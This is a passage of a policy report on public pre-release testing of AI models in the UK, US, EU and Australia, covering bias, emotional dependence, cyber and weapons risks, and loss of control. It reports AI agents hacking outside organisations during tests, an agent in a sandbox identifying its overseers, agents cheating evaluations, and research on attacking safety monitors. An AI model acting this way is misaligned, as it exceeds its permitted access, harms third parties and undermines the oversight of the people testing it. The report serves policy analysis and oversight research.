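A developer has more discretion over risks to fundamental rights than over cyber-attack, which it must always assess. Fundamental rights in EU law include freedom from discrimination, so a developer has to consider whether its model could discriminate on a large scale. A chatbot that steers millions of poorer teenagers away from diplomacy might well do so. But the developer makes the first judgement, and if it decides that the risk is not systemic, it need not assess it further. The European Commission seems to take the wider risks seriously. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*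 (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks that signatories must always assess.

Probably none of these duties would apply to the imagined companion chatbot. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to developers of the most advanced models, not to the systems that companies build on models. The chatbot's maker uses a modest, older model, and the features that make lonely users dependent on the chatbot, such as its memory, are part of the system.

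The Code also requires developers to assess their own models. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The office can therefore learn before a launch that a company has found signs of manipulation. But reading a company's report is not the same as a public body testing the model, and the office would have trouble noticing a problem the company had missed.

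### The evaluators the AI Office has hired

The Commission has started paying for tests of its own. Its tender notice for technical help with AI safety, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six contracts. Four cover the four risks that signatories must always assess, a fifth covers "sociotechnical risks", and the sixth is for software and computing to test AI agents.

For each of the five risks, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm could happen and how much risk would be too much. The workshops are meant to produce the kind of thresholds that AI Now found missing. The contractor then develops tests that only the Commission can see and adapts public ones. The office can also order red teaming or uplift studies as needed.

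FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years, it will provide methods and "assessments of frontier AI models", according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It is also a subcontractor for red teaming on harmful manipulation. One of its partners, SecureBio, had already won a contract from CAISI to develop biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026), so the European and American tests may have much in common.

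The sociotechnical contract has no obvious British or American equivalent. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) reports that the consultancy's work began in January and will run until the end of 2028. Technopolis will develop ways to identify sociotechnical risks, report on them regularly and run evaluations "as required". Its partners include Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that studies bias in algorithms. This suggests that the work covers discrimination, although neither the tender notice nor Technopolis defines "sociotechnical".

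The lead contractors for cyber-attack, loss of control and manipulation do not seem to have identified themselves publicly. FAR.AI's subcontract shows that at least the manipulation contract has been awarded.

These contracts are the best evidence that the Commission is acting on the wider European list, but they are small. The tender's total value was €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. If every contract lasts three years, that is about €3 million a year for all six, far less than either institute's budget. Britain's experience is also a reason for caution, since AISI's early "sociotechnical" work never led to a published bias test of an unreleased model.

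### Can the Commission test a model before release?

The European Commission probably cannot test a model before release without the developer's consent. It can demand access only to a "general-purpose AI model", and the legal definition, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model still being tested two weeks before launch appears to fit that exclusion.

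The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes a separate exemption in the Act for any "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, extends this exemption beyond academic science to product-oriented testing. In its public guide to the law, the European Commission also treats research and prototyping before release as exempt.

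Under the July regulation, the Commission can act urgently to prevent a company from making a model available on the market if the company appears to have broken the law. This power may only allow the Commission to stop further sales of a model, not its launch. The Commission cannot use a regulation of this kind to extend the Act itself, and a company also "makes available" a model that has been on sale for months.

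A developer may use a new model in its own business for months, or give it to selected partners, before the public can buy it. A better argument is that, on one reading of the Act, such a model is already in service or on the market, so the Commission could demand access to it before the general release. The AI Office does not seem to have tried this. The argument would also be of little help with a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first supplied only to American organisations.

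Even if the Commission has to wait for the launch, it could start testing that day and later have the model changed or withdrawn. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, this could prevent most of the harm from biased advice, because that harm builds up as more people use the model. It would be much less useful for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The Commission does not appear to have tested a released model under Article 92 either. Its contractors may have tried their methods on products that anyone can use, which requires no legal power, but they have published no results. The AI Office may also lack the staff to carry out many full evaluations. In May 2026 Christoph described the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small. He cited a report in which the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose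 models by 2030.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

So far the Commission has used its power to request information from developers. In early September 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that it had sent some developers requests about cyber security, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She did not name the companies.

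In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

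On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If those answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have a legal ground for evaluating the companies' models itself, without first opening a formal investigation.

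The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for testing. Lawyers argued in October that the Act does not cover either incident because both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

How well the exemption would protect the companies depends on facts that are not yet clear. It covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it would be a weaker defence for any model that customers were already using. It also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent was being tested in those conditions if it attacked a real company's computers. The companies could reply that they never intended to test in the real world, and that an accident does not change what kind of test it was.

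If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little power while a developer is still discovering what a new model will do. AISI and CAISI work during that period, but only by invitation. If the Commission wins, it could at least require companies to contain their tests safely, but that alone would not entitle it to test an unreleased model.

The inquiries also deal mostly with risks that public bodies already test for. Agents that break out and hack other organisations raise concerns about cyber-attack and loss of control, and AISI tests for both. Nobody has reported a formal request about manipulation or discrimination. A new regulator can reasonably start with the summer's incidents, and four months is not long. But for now the law has widened what developers must consider and what the Commission is preparing to test, without adding any known test by a public body before release. Technopolis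 has until the end of 2028 to help add one for bias, and even then the Commission would probably need a developer's permission to run it before a launch.

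## Discrimination and emotional dependence, two harms left to other bodies

When Peter Kyle told the British institute not to focus on bias, he assured Parliament that other parts of his department were dealing with it. No minister has said who should check new chatbots for emotional dependence before release, although the institute researches the subject. Other bodies work on both harms, but few of them have access to models before release, and none is known to have tested an unreleased model for either harm.

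### What the Fairness Innovation Challenge paid for

Kyle was referring to the Fairness Innovation Challenge and to work on AI assurance. The Challenge was a grant competition that opened in 2023 and ended in March 2025, the month after he cited it. It awarded a little over £465,000 to four projects (DSIT, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2025), less than a hundredth of AISI's annual budget.

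Three of the projects examined specialised software. The Open University studied its own system for predicting which students need help, and found varying levels of gender and disability bias. King's College London worked on a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. The model did worse for patients with short medical records. The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, which judges whether financial text is positive or negative. It found no significant difference in how FinBERT judged statements about richer and poorer parts of the world, though the model behaved inconsistently on real news.

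Only the fourth project tested general-purpose language models. Coefficient Systems and Bays Consulting wrote CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. They asked nine models to rank eight CVs at a time for each of four jobs, and repeated each ranking 200 times.

The models showed racial and gender bias, but which groups they favoured depended on the job. One model favoured black candidates and women for a job in human resources, but Asian candidates and men for one in software engineering. A tester who tried only one job could therefore misjudge whom the model disadvantages.

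DSIT does not name the nine models. Some may have been frontier models at the time, but nothing suggests that the team had early access to an unreleased one. The companies turned their method into Fairground, a free toolkit for developers of recruitment software. So the Challenge produced a test that AISI could adapt, but it didn't make anyone responsible for running it on new models. Sophie Carr, who runs Bays Consulting, saw a "pressing need for standardised oversight".

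The assurance work is mostly meant to help private firms that check AI systems for paying customers. In September 2025 the department published a roadmap for this market and promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A larger market could well produce better bias tests, but the developer that hires a firm decides what the firm may examine.

### What British regulators can demand

The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office both supported the Challenge. Neither can block a new AI product, but they have considerable powers to obtain information.

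Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the information commissioner can force a company to allow an inspection of how it handles personal data, even before it launches a product. In the Challenge report, the office says that compliance "starts at the design stage". Developers train models on text that contains much personal data, which the law requires them to use fairly, so the office could probably ask a developer about bias before a release. It would find it harder to enforce an inspection at a laboratory in California, and there is no public sign that it has tested an unreleased frontier model for bias.

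The equality commission can demand documents and information under the Equality Act 2006. To investigate a particular company, it must suspect that the company has broken equality law, and it is hard to suspect discrimination by a model that nobody has used. It can also hold a general inquiry without such a suspicion. In an inquiry into AI in recruitment, it could ask developers for their own bias results, including results for models in development. But it is not clear that the commission could demand access to the models themselves.

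### What American agencies do about bias

NIST has long tested face recognition for bias. In 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many wrongly matched Asian and black faces between 10 and 100 times as often as white ones. Developers submit their software voluntarily and can do so before it goes on sale. NIST has therefore shown that a government laboratory can measure bias in a product before customers buy it.

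It does not appear to run anything similar for language models, although its AI consortium has a group on bias.

Federal enforcement against discrimination has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice unintentionally disadvantages a group. Many complaints about biased models would be disparate-impact cases, because it is hard to prove that anyone meant a model to discriminate.

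That leaves much of the work to cities and courts. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against black, female and older applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind to target hiring algorithms broadly. The law and the lawsuit both concern tools that employers use, and neither gives a public body access to an unreleased model.

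### A bias test that would fit before a launch

Gao and colleagues also ran a test that an institute could copy. They wrote pairs of applications for about 6,000 real American job adverts. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. A language model saw one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a telephone interview.

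Each of 14 released models judged 24,024 pairs of applicants. Only the pairs in which a model accepted one applicant and rejected the other affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-sounding names. An earlier field experiment with employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

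Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of black names. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Earlier results can therefore be a poor guide to a new model, which is a good reason to repeat the test at each release.

The reversal also weakens the objection that bias is too political for a public tester. Because the test measures gaps in either direction, a government worried about chatbots that favour minorities would find the figures as useful as one worried about racism.

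The researchers used ordinary commercial access. The race test requires 48,048 one-word answers, which a model could probably produce within a day, so AISI could easily run it alongside its existing automated tests.

It would not show how a finished hiring system behaves. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of AI in hiring, notes that models' answers change with the wording of the instructions and the order of the candidates. It cites an audit in which ties and order preferences were comparable in size to the demographic differences the auditors wanted to measure. Gao and colleagues avoided order effects by showing candidates one at a time, but they used only one set of instructions.

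A good test result before release can't show that every hiring tool built on the model will be fair, because employers will write their own instructions and their applicants will differ in more than their names. But a tester can give a new model and its predecessor the same varied instructions and tell the developer whether the new one discriminates more.

### How many people depend on chatbots

The AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British population. A third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, with 8% doing so every week and 4% every day. Most of these users turned to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and few used dedicated companion apps. Much of the emotional use in Britain therefore involves the kinds of models that AISI already receives before release.

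To look for emotional dependence on chatbots, as distinct from using them for comfort, AISI studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The forum normally had about 33 posts an hour. During one outage the number rose more than thirtyfold, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post during an outage are probably the most attached users, so the posts show that some users feel withdrawal-like distress but not how common it is.

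OpenAI has given a rough estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of emotional dependence. That came to about 1.2 million people when ChatGPT had 800 million users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

### AISI's trial of warm and cold chatbots

The best evidence about causes comes from researchers at Oxford and AISI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, to produce five versions that differed in friendliness. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant.

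The researchers randomly assigned 2,026 British adults to one of the versions. The participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, participants became sadder about ending their conversations, and their sadness averaged about 6 points higher with the warm versions.

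Kirk and colleagues treat wanting something more while liking it less as a sign that dependence may be forming. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers would expect one extra person to show it for every 20 who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, and one extra for every 12 who discussed personal matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one.

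The month of warm conversation had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The political conversations may have done some good, since the personal group did about as well as people who had only one conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation.

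Results from other studies are mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people that found no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, dependence or contact with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 183 people in which an AI companion did not change loneliness overall, and a word game was more habit-forming than the companion.

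*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily involved with the chatbots had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people. The links were small, and nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. Unhappy people may also turn to chatbots because they already see fewer friends.

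The evidence is thus fairly good that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment, but weaker that this harms the average user. A few people could still be severely harmed even if the average user is not, and the lawsuits concern such cases.

### The American response to companion chatbots

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. The table shows how long afterwards the main responses came.

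| Date | Response | Time since public launch |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues after the suicide of her 14-year-old son | 2 years 1 month |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | 2 years 11 months |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens inquiry into companion chatbots | 3 years |
| November 2025 | New York's law on AI companions takes effect | 3 years 2 months |
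| Late 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | About 3 years 2 months |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect, and Garcia's case settles in principle | 3 years 4 months |

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to answer questions about how they test for harm before and after launch. The FTC could learn from the answers that a company had tested badly, but it was not running any tests itself.

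A year later the FTC began a much wider investigation of AI companies, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on 30 September. By mid-October it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The subpoenas followed recent safety incidents, so emotional dependence may be only a small part of the investigation, or no part of it.

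State laws in New York and California require operators of companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California's law also requires regular reminders for children to take a break, and lets injured users sue. Neither law requires a public body to test a chatbot before launch.

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked the companies to test for this behavior before release and to let independent researchers examine unreleased systems. The letter was only a request, but the attorneys general have some influence because they can sue the companies.

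Garcia's case was one of five lawsuits over harm to young people that settled in principle in January 2026, according to *CompanionBench* (2026). Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the developer should have tested its product for emotional dependence before offering it to teenagers.

### What a developer found after its own launch

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that an earlier test could have helped. The company released the model in August 2025 and updated ChatGPT's default version of it in October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had also created a new test for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment.

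The August version scored 0.507 on this test and the October version 0.976, where 1 means that no reply broke OpenAI's rules. Almost half of the August version's replies in the test therefore broke the rules. The test uses difficult conversations, so the share in ordinary use would be much lower. But people were already using the August version, and a tester with the same questions could have found the weakness before the launch.

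OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. This makes the company more likely to notice a problem in its next model, but the public still has to rely on OpenAI's own definition of unhealthy attachment and its own scoring.

### Who could test before release

The two harms differ most in whether a suitable test is ready, and least in who can obtain a model.

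| | Discrimination | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | British equality and data protection regulators, New York City, American courts | FTC, attorneys general, American courts |
| Can they see a model before release? | The information commissioner perhaps, in part. The others have no general right to test one | No general right to test one |
| Are tests ready? | Yes, for example with paired job applications | Partly. Question sets are quick, but trials take weeks |

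AISI does see models before release, and its *Navigating the uncharted* lists emotional dependence as one of four priorities for its societal resilience team. But that team monitors AI that people already use. AISI has also funded research on AI companions at Trinity College Dublin, and it works with Microsoft to study sensitive conversations. Kyle's instruction gives AISI little reason to do similar work on discrimination.

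One reply is that public bodies should test after release, because neither harm exists until real people use a finished product. This is largely right about the amount of harm. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. It found that changes in how close people felt to the chatbot came more from repeated use than from whether it remembered them. A tester who has an unreleased model for three days can't observe a month of use, and couldn't ethically recruit suicidal teenagers to study how the model affects them.

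The argument is much weaker for the model's own tendencies. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 released models the same 100 prompts and scored how strongly each model's responses encouraged a relationship with the user. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. A tester could put the same prompts to an unreleased model in an afternoon.

The trial helps interpret such a score. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions of Llama, and the typical model released in 2025 was also moderately warm. A tester could therefore warn a developer that a new model is close to the risky range without running a month-long experiment. The warning would be uncertain, because people may respond differently to a newer model with the same score.

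AISI could use the tiers it already planned for its other tests. It would begin with the prompts. If a model seemed much warmer than its predecessor, AISI could simulate long conversations and then recruit volunteers. A four-week trial would just fit within the longest period the American executive order allows for cyber review. But the developer would have to let hundreds of strangers use a secret product, and might reasonably refuse.

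Testing a model before its release is often too early for companion apps, because the characters and notifications that bring lonely users back are added later, in the app. A public body would have to test the app before it launches, but the security institutes' agreements with the large developers do not cover the company that makes the app.

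## Which risks have a public tester before release, domain by domain

As with discrimination and emotional dependence, there is no public evidence that governments test for most everyday harms before a model is released. The table compares eleven risk domains. Governments have tested unreleased models in four of them: cyber-attack, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and safeguards. The American government has probably done so in a fifth, nuclear and radiological weapons. There is no public evidence of such tests in the other six.

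In the table, "studied after release" covers any research by a public body that does not clearly involve an unreleased model. "Power without known tests" means the body can legally demand access to a model but is not publicly known to have tested one for that risk.

| Risk domain | AISI | CAISI and other American agencies | European Commission | Other national institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Tested before release | Tested before release | Studied after release | Studied after release |
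| Biological and chemical weapons | Tested before release | Tested before release | Power without known tests | Nothing found |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Nothing found | Probably tested before release | Power without known tests | Nothing found |
| Loss of control | Tested before release | Studied after release | Power without known tests | Studied after release |
| Safeguards | Tested before release | Tested before release | Studied after release | Studied after release |
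| Fraud and child sexual abuse material | Studied after release | Nothing found | Power without known tests | Studied after release (fraud only) |
| Political persuasion | Studied after release | Studied after release (Chinese party narratives only) | Power without known tests | Nothing found |
| Emotional dependence | Studied after release | Studied after release | Power without known tests | Nothing found |
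| Discrimination | Studied after release (2023 only) | Nothing found for language models | Power without known tests | Nothing found |
| Privacy | Nothing found | Studied after release (data theft only) | Power without known tests | Studied after release |
| Effects on jobs | Studied after release | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

The Commission's power probably begins only when a model is on the market. For most of the lower rows, that power also depends on the harm counting as a systemic risk. The last column is the least certain because it is based mainly on joint exercises and official statements. The Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes may have run other tests on their own.

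### Cyber-attack and weapons

Cyber-attack and safeguards have the same marks because the same number of public bodies test each, but those bodies have published more testing on cyber-attack.

AISI is still making its cyber tests harder. On 1 December 2026 it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra and two older OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network had been through a security review and contained no planted weaknesses, so a model could succeed only by finding an unintended one. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It is unclear whether AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November.

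American cyber testing may also grow. A senior NSA official wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme, so outsiders cannot tell how many models it now covers.

Biology looks neglected by comparison, partly because testers keep many results private. A test by SecureBio, a non-government evaluator that also works for CAISI, shows some of what testing before release can achieve. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the evaluators got access on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused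 every request, and the evaluators delivered their final report four days before the launch.

Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so ordinary users might never have noticed the weakness. But anyone who got past the filters would now face a second obstacle.

For chemistry, the evidence is thinner. Both institutes have developed chemistry tests, but their reports on particular unreleased models describe only biology.

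Public testing for nuclear risks is mainly American. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, has assessed Anthropic's models for proliferation risks since April 2024. NNSA and Anthropic have also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic uses it on real conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

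In October 2024 President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). CyberScoop reported that CAISI has also tested whether models can help with nuclear weapons. It is unclear from these reports whether the models were unreleased, but CAISI's agreements allow both classified testing and testing before release, so the government has probably run classified tests on unreleased models.

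Nothing similar is public in Britain. Peter Kyle named chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear ones, when he renamed AISI. Britain has its own nuclear weapons scientists and may be testing models in secret, or it may leave the subject to the Americans. The need may also be smaller than in biology, because someone who learns from a chatbot how a bomb works still has to get uranium or plutonium. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, argues that physical barriers and well-established security already reduce the nuclear risk substantially.

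### Loss of control

Britain has published far more than anyone else on loss of control, including alignment tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI has also begun to examine the systems meant to catch a misbehaving model. Its list of publications includes a July 2026 account of attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

UK AISI has also tested whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer system meant to contain them. In another experiment, staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. It still identified AISI and one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI reported this in April 2026, three months before agents in its cyber tests attacked real people and organisations.

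The American record is harder to judge. In 2024 the American institute tested unreleased models on software and AI development, skills a model might need to act without human help. CAISI has since studied agents that cheat in evaluations. Neither the tests nor the later research shows how an unreleased American model behaves when it has a chance to escape human control.

On 9 October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. The government will therefore hear more about agents that have already misbehaved, but incident reports cannot replace testing for misbehaviour before release. Britain clearly leads in published tests for loss of control, though perhaps not in testing overall.

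### The joint exercises

AISI, CAISI and the Commission's AI Office belong to a network with the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and refocused it on how to evaluate AI.

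The network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Testing safeguards across languages is important because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

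The third exercise covered cyber-attack and two everyday harms: agents leaking sensitive information and agents helping with fraud. Singapore led the work on the everyday harms. The institutes gave about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to two models working as agents. They used two other models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely, and human annotators reviewed the judgements.

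UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one of the two agents tested behaved safely in at most about 57% of cases in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. For a few combinations of model and risk, the rate reached 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation. The tasks and models differed between the exercises, so the comparison only weakly suggests that models are less safe as agents than in conversation.

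The automatic judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human annotators about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. Automatic scoring makes testing before release quick, but if the judge is wrong about one case in four, the tester needs people to check the answers in every language while the developer waits to launch.

For the cyber work, the Australian institute, the AI Office and AISI ran two sets of hacking challenges on two open-source models, varying the settings to see which ones changed the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could use on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faulty virtual machines affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low.

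The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the office ran some of these tests itself. The Commission therefore has some practical experience of testing, but gained it without using its legal powers.

This testing does not add a public tester before release. The institutes kept the models anonymous, so readers can't tell from the results which company's agent leaks data. UK AISI also wrote that the main purpose was to improve testing methods, not to examine what the models could do. An institute could still reuse the tasks on an unreleased model.

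The network's first guide to good practice, finished in July 2026, is meant to help outside evaluators choose benchmarks, use settings that make results comparable, and get the best performance out of a model. It should help them measure a chosen risk more reliably, but they still have to choose which risk to test. After hosting members in San Diego in December 2025, CAISI promised to keep advocating "U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST. CAISI has less reason to push for tests of harms outside its mandate.

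### Australia's division of the work

In May 2026, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* described Australia's institute as still being set up and promised joint research with AISI. Two months later, ministers wrote in the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* that the institute had begun safety testing of frontier systems. The ministers named neither the models nor the risks, so this testing can't be assigned to a row of the table.

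The institute may already have early access to some models. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic will take part in joint safety and security evaluations with the institute, and that the company has similar arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The memorandum, which the Australian Government published, mentions exchanges on risks "relevant to safety and national security". That wording is broader than CAISI's mandate because it includes safety as well as national security, but it does not commit Anthropic to providing a model before release.

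Australia has also separated frontier risks from everyday harms. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, described them as two "horizons" of AI safety. His first horizon covers children's safety, workplace surveillance and the fairness of automated decisions about people's welfare. He called dealing with these harms "ordinary, foundational work".

The Australian government has given most of that work to particular ministers. The attorney-general is responsible for privacy and for automated decisions by federal agencies, the workplace minister for safety at work, and the communications minister for a new "digital duty of care" that would make companies build in safety from the start. Australians therefore know which minister to complain to, whereas Britain has not named anyone to be responsible for bias in new models.

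But these ministers will mostly make rules for companies. The duty of care might well lead the maker of a companion chatbot to test for dependence before launch, but the company would be testing its own product. Australia's AI Safety Institute says it monitors how AI affects families, communities and businesses, and will give regulators technical help. That help could come to include testing unreleased models for everyday harms if a regulator asked for it.

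### NIST's new evaluation platform

In July 2026, NIST opened another route to testing in the United States, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which is separate from CAISI's work with developers. Companies volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data it keeps private, so the models cannot have learned the answers in training. NIST (2026) announced three initial image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

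These tasks appear to measure how well a model works, not what harm it might do. Misreading a genomics image makes a model a poor laboratory tool, but it is little evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The platform also started with results from only one model.

NIST's testing could become more useful for everyday harms because outsiders can contribute tests. According to the agency's road map, they can offer a dataset and a task, and NIST eventually hopes to have hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026). For example, a university could submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. NIST would keep the applications private and report how often each model treated the two applicants differently.

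Several obstacles make this hard to use as a check before release. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names the models, and a company about to launch a model has little reason to volunteer for a public bias score. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, so the result might come after the launch. In the early phases, NIST will also choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects them to have.

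Politics may be another obstacle. After the White House's instruction on diversity, equity and inclusion, NIST's managers may hesitate to add a discrimination test, even one that would also detect bias against white applicants or men.

NIST must also consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). This could help investigators recognise a faked voice or picture, but it would not measure how readily a new model helps a fraudster make one.

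CAISI also helps the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the federal government, test models before officials use them. The GSA says this work supports USAi, its AI platform for federal staff. These tests can come long after a model's public release, so they don't count as tests before release either.

### Audits required by law

Some governments will make developers pay for outside checks. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will count as public testers only if they are government bodies.

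Annual audits also fit badly with how often companies release models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor who visited once a year could find poor procedures at a company, but the company might release several models between visits. The audits would protect users better if companies had to show the auditor's latest findings to a regulator before each launch.

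Australia may go further. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. The rules will require reports of security breaches and independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). It is not yet clear who would carry out the checks, whether they would come before release, or which risks they would cover.

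The announcement followed a series of hacking incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model breached an Australian government website, so the checks will probably start with cyber-attack and loss of control, which already have public testers. But if the regulator can refuse a launch until it has seen the results, it would have a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has.

### Why six domains have no public tester

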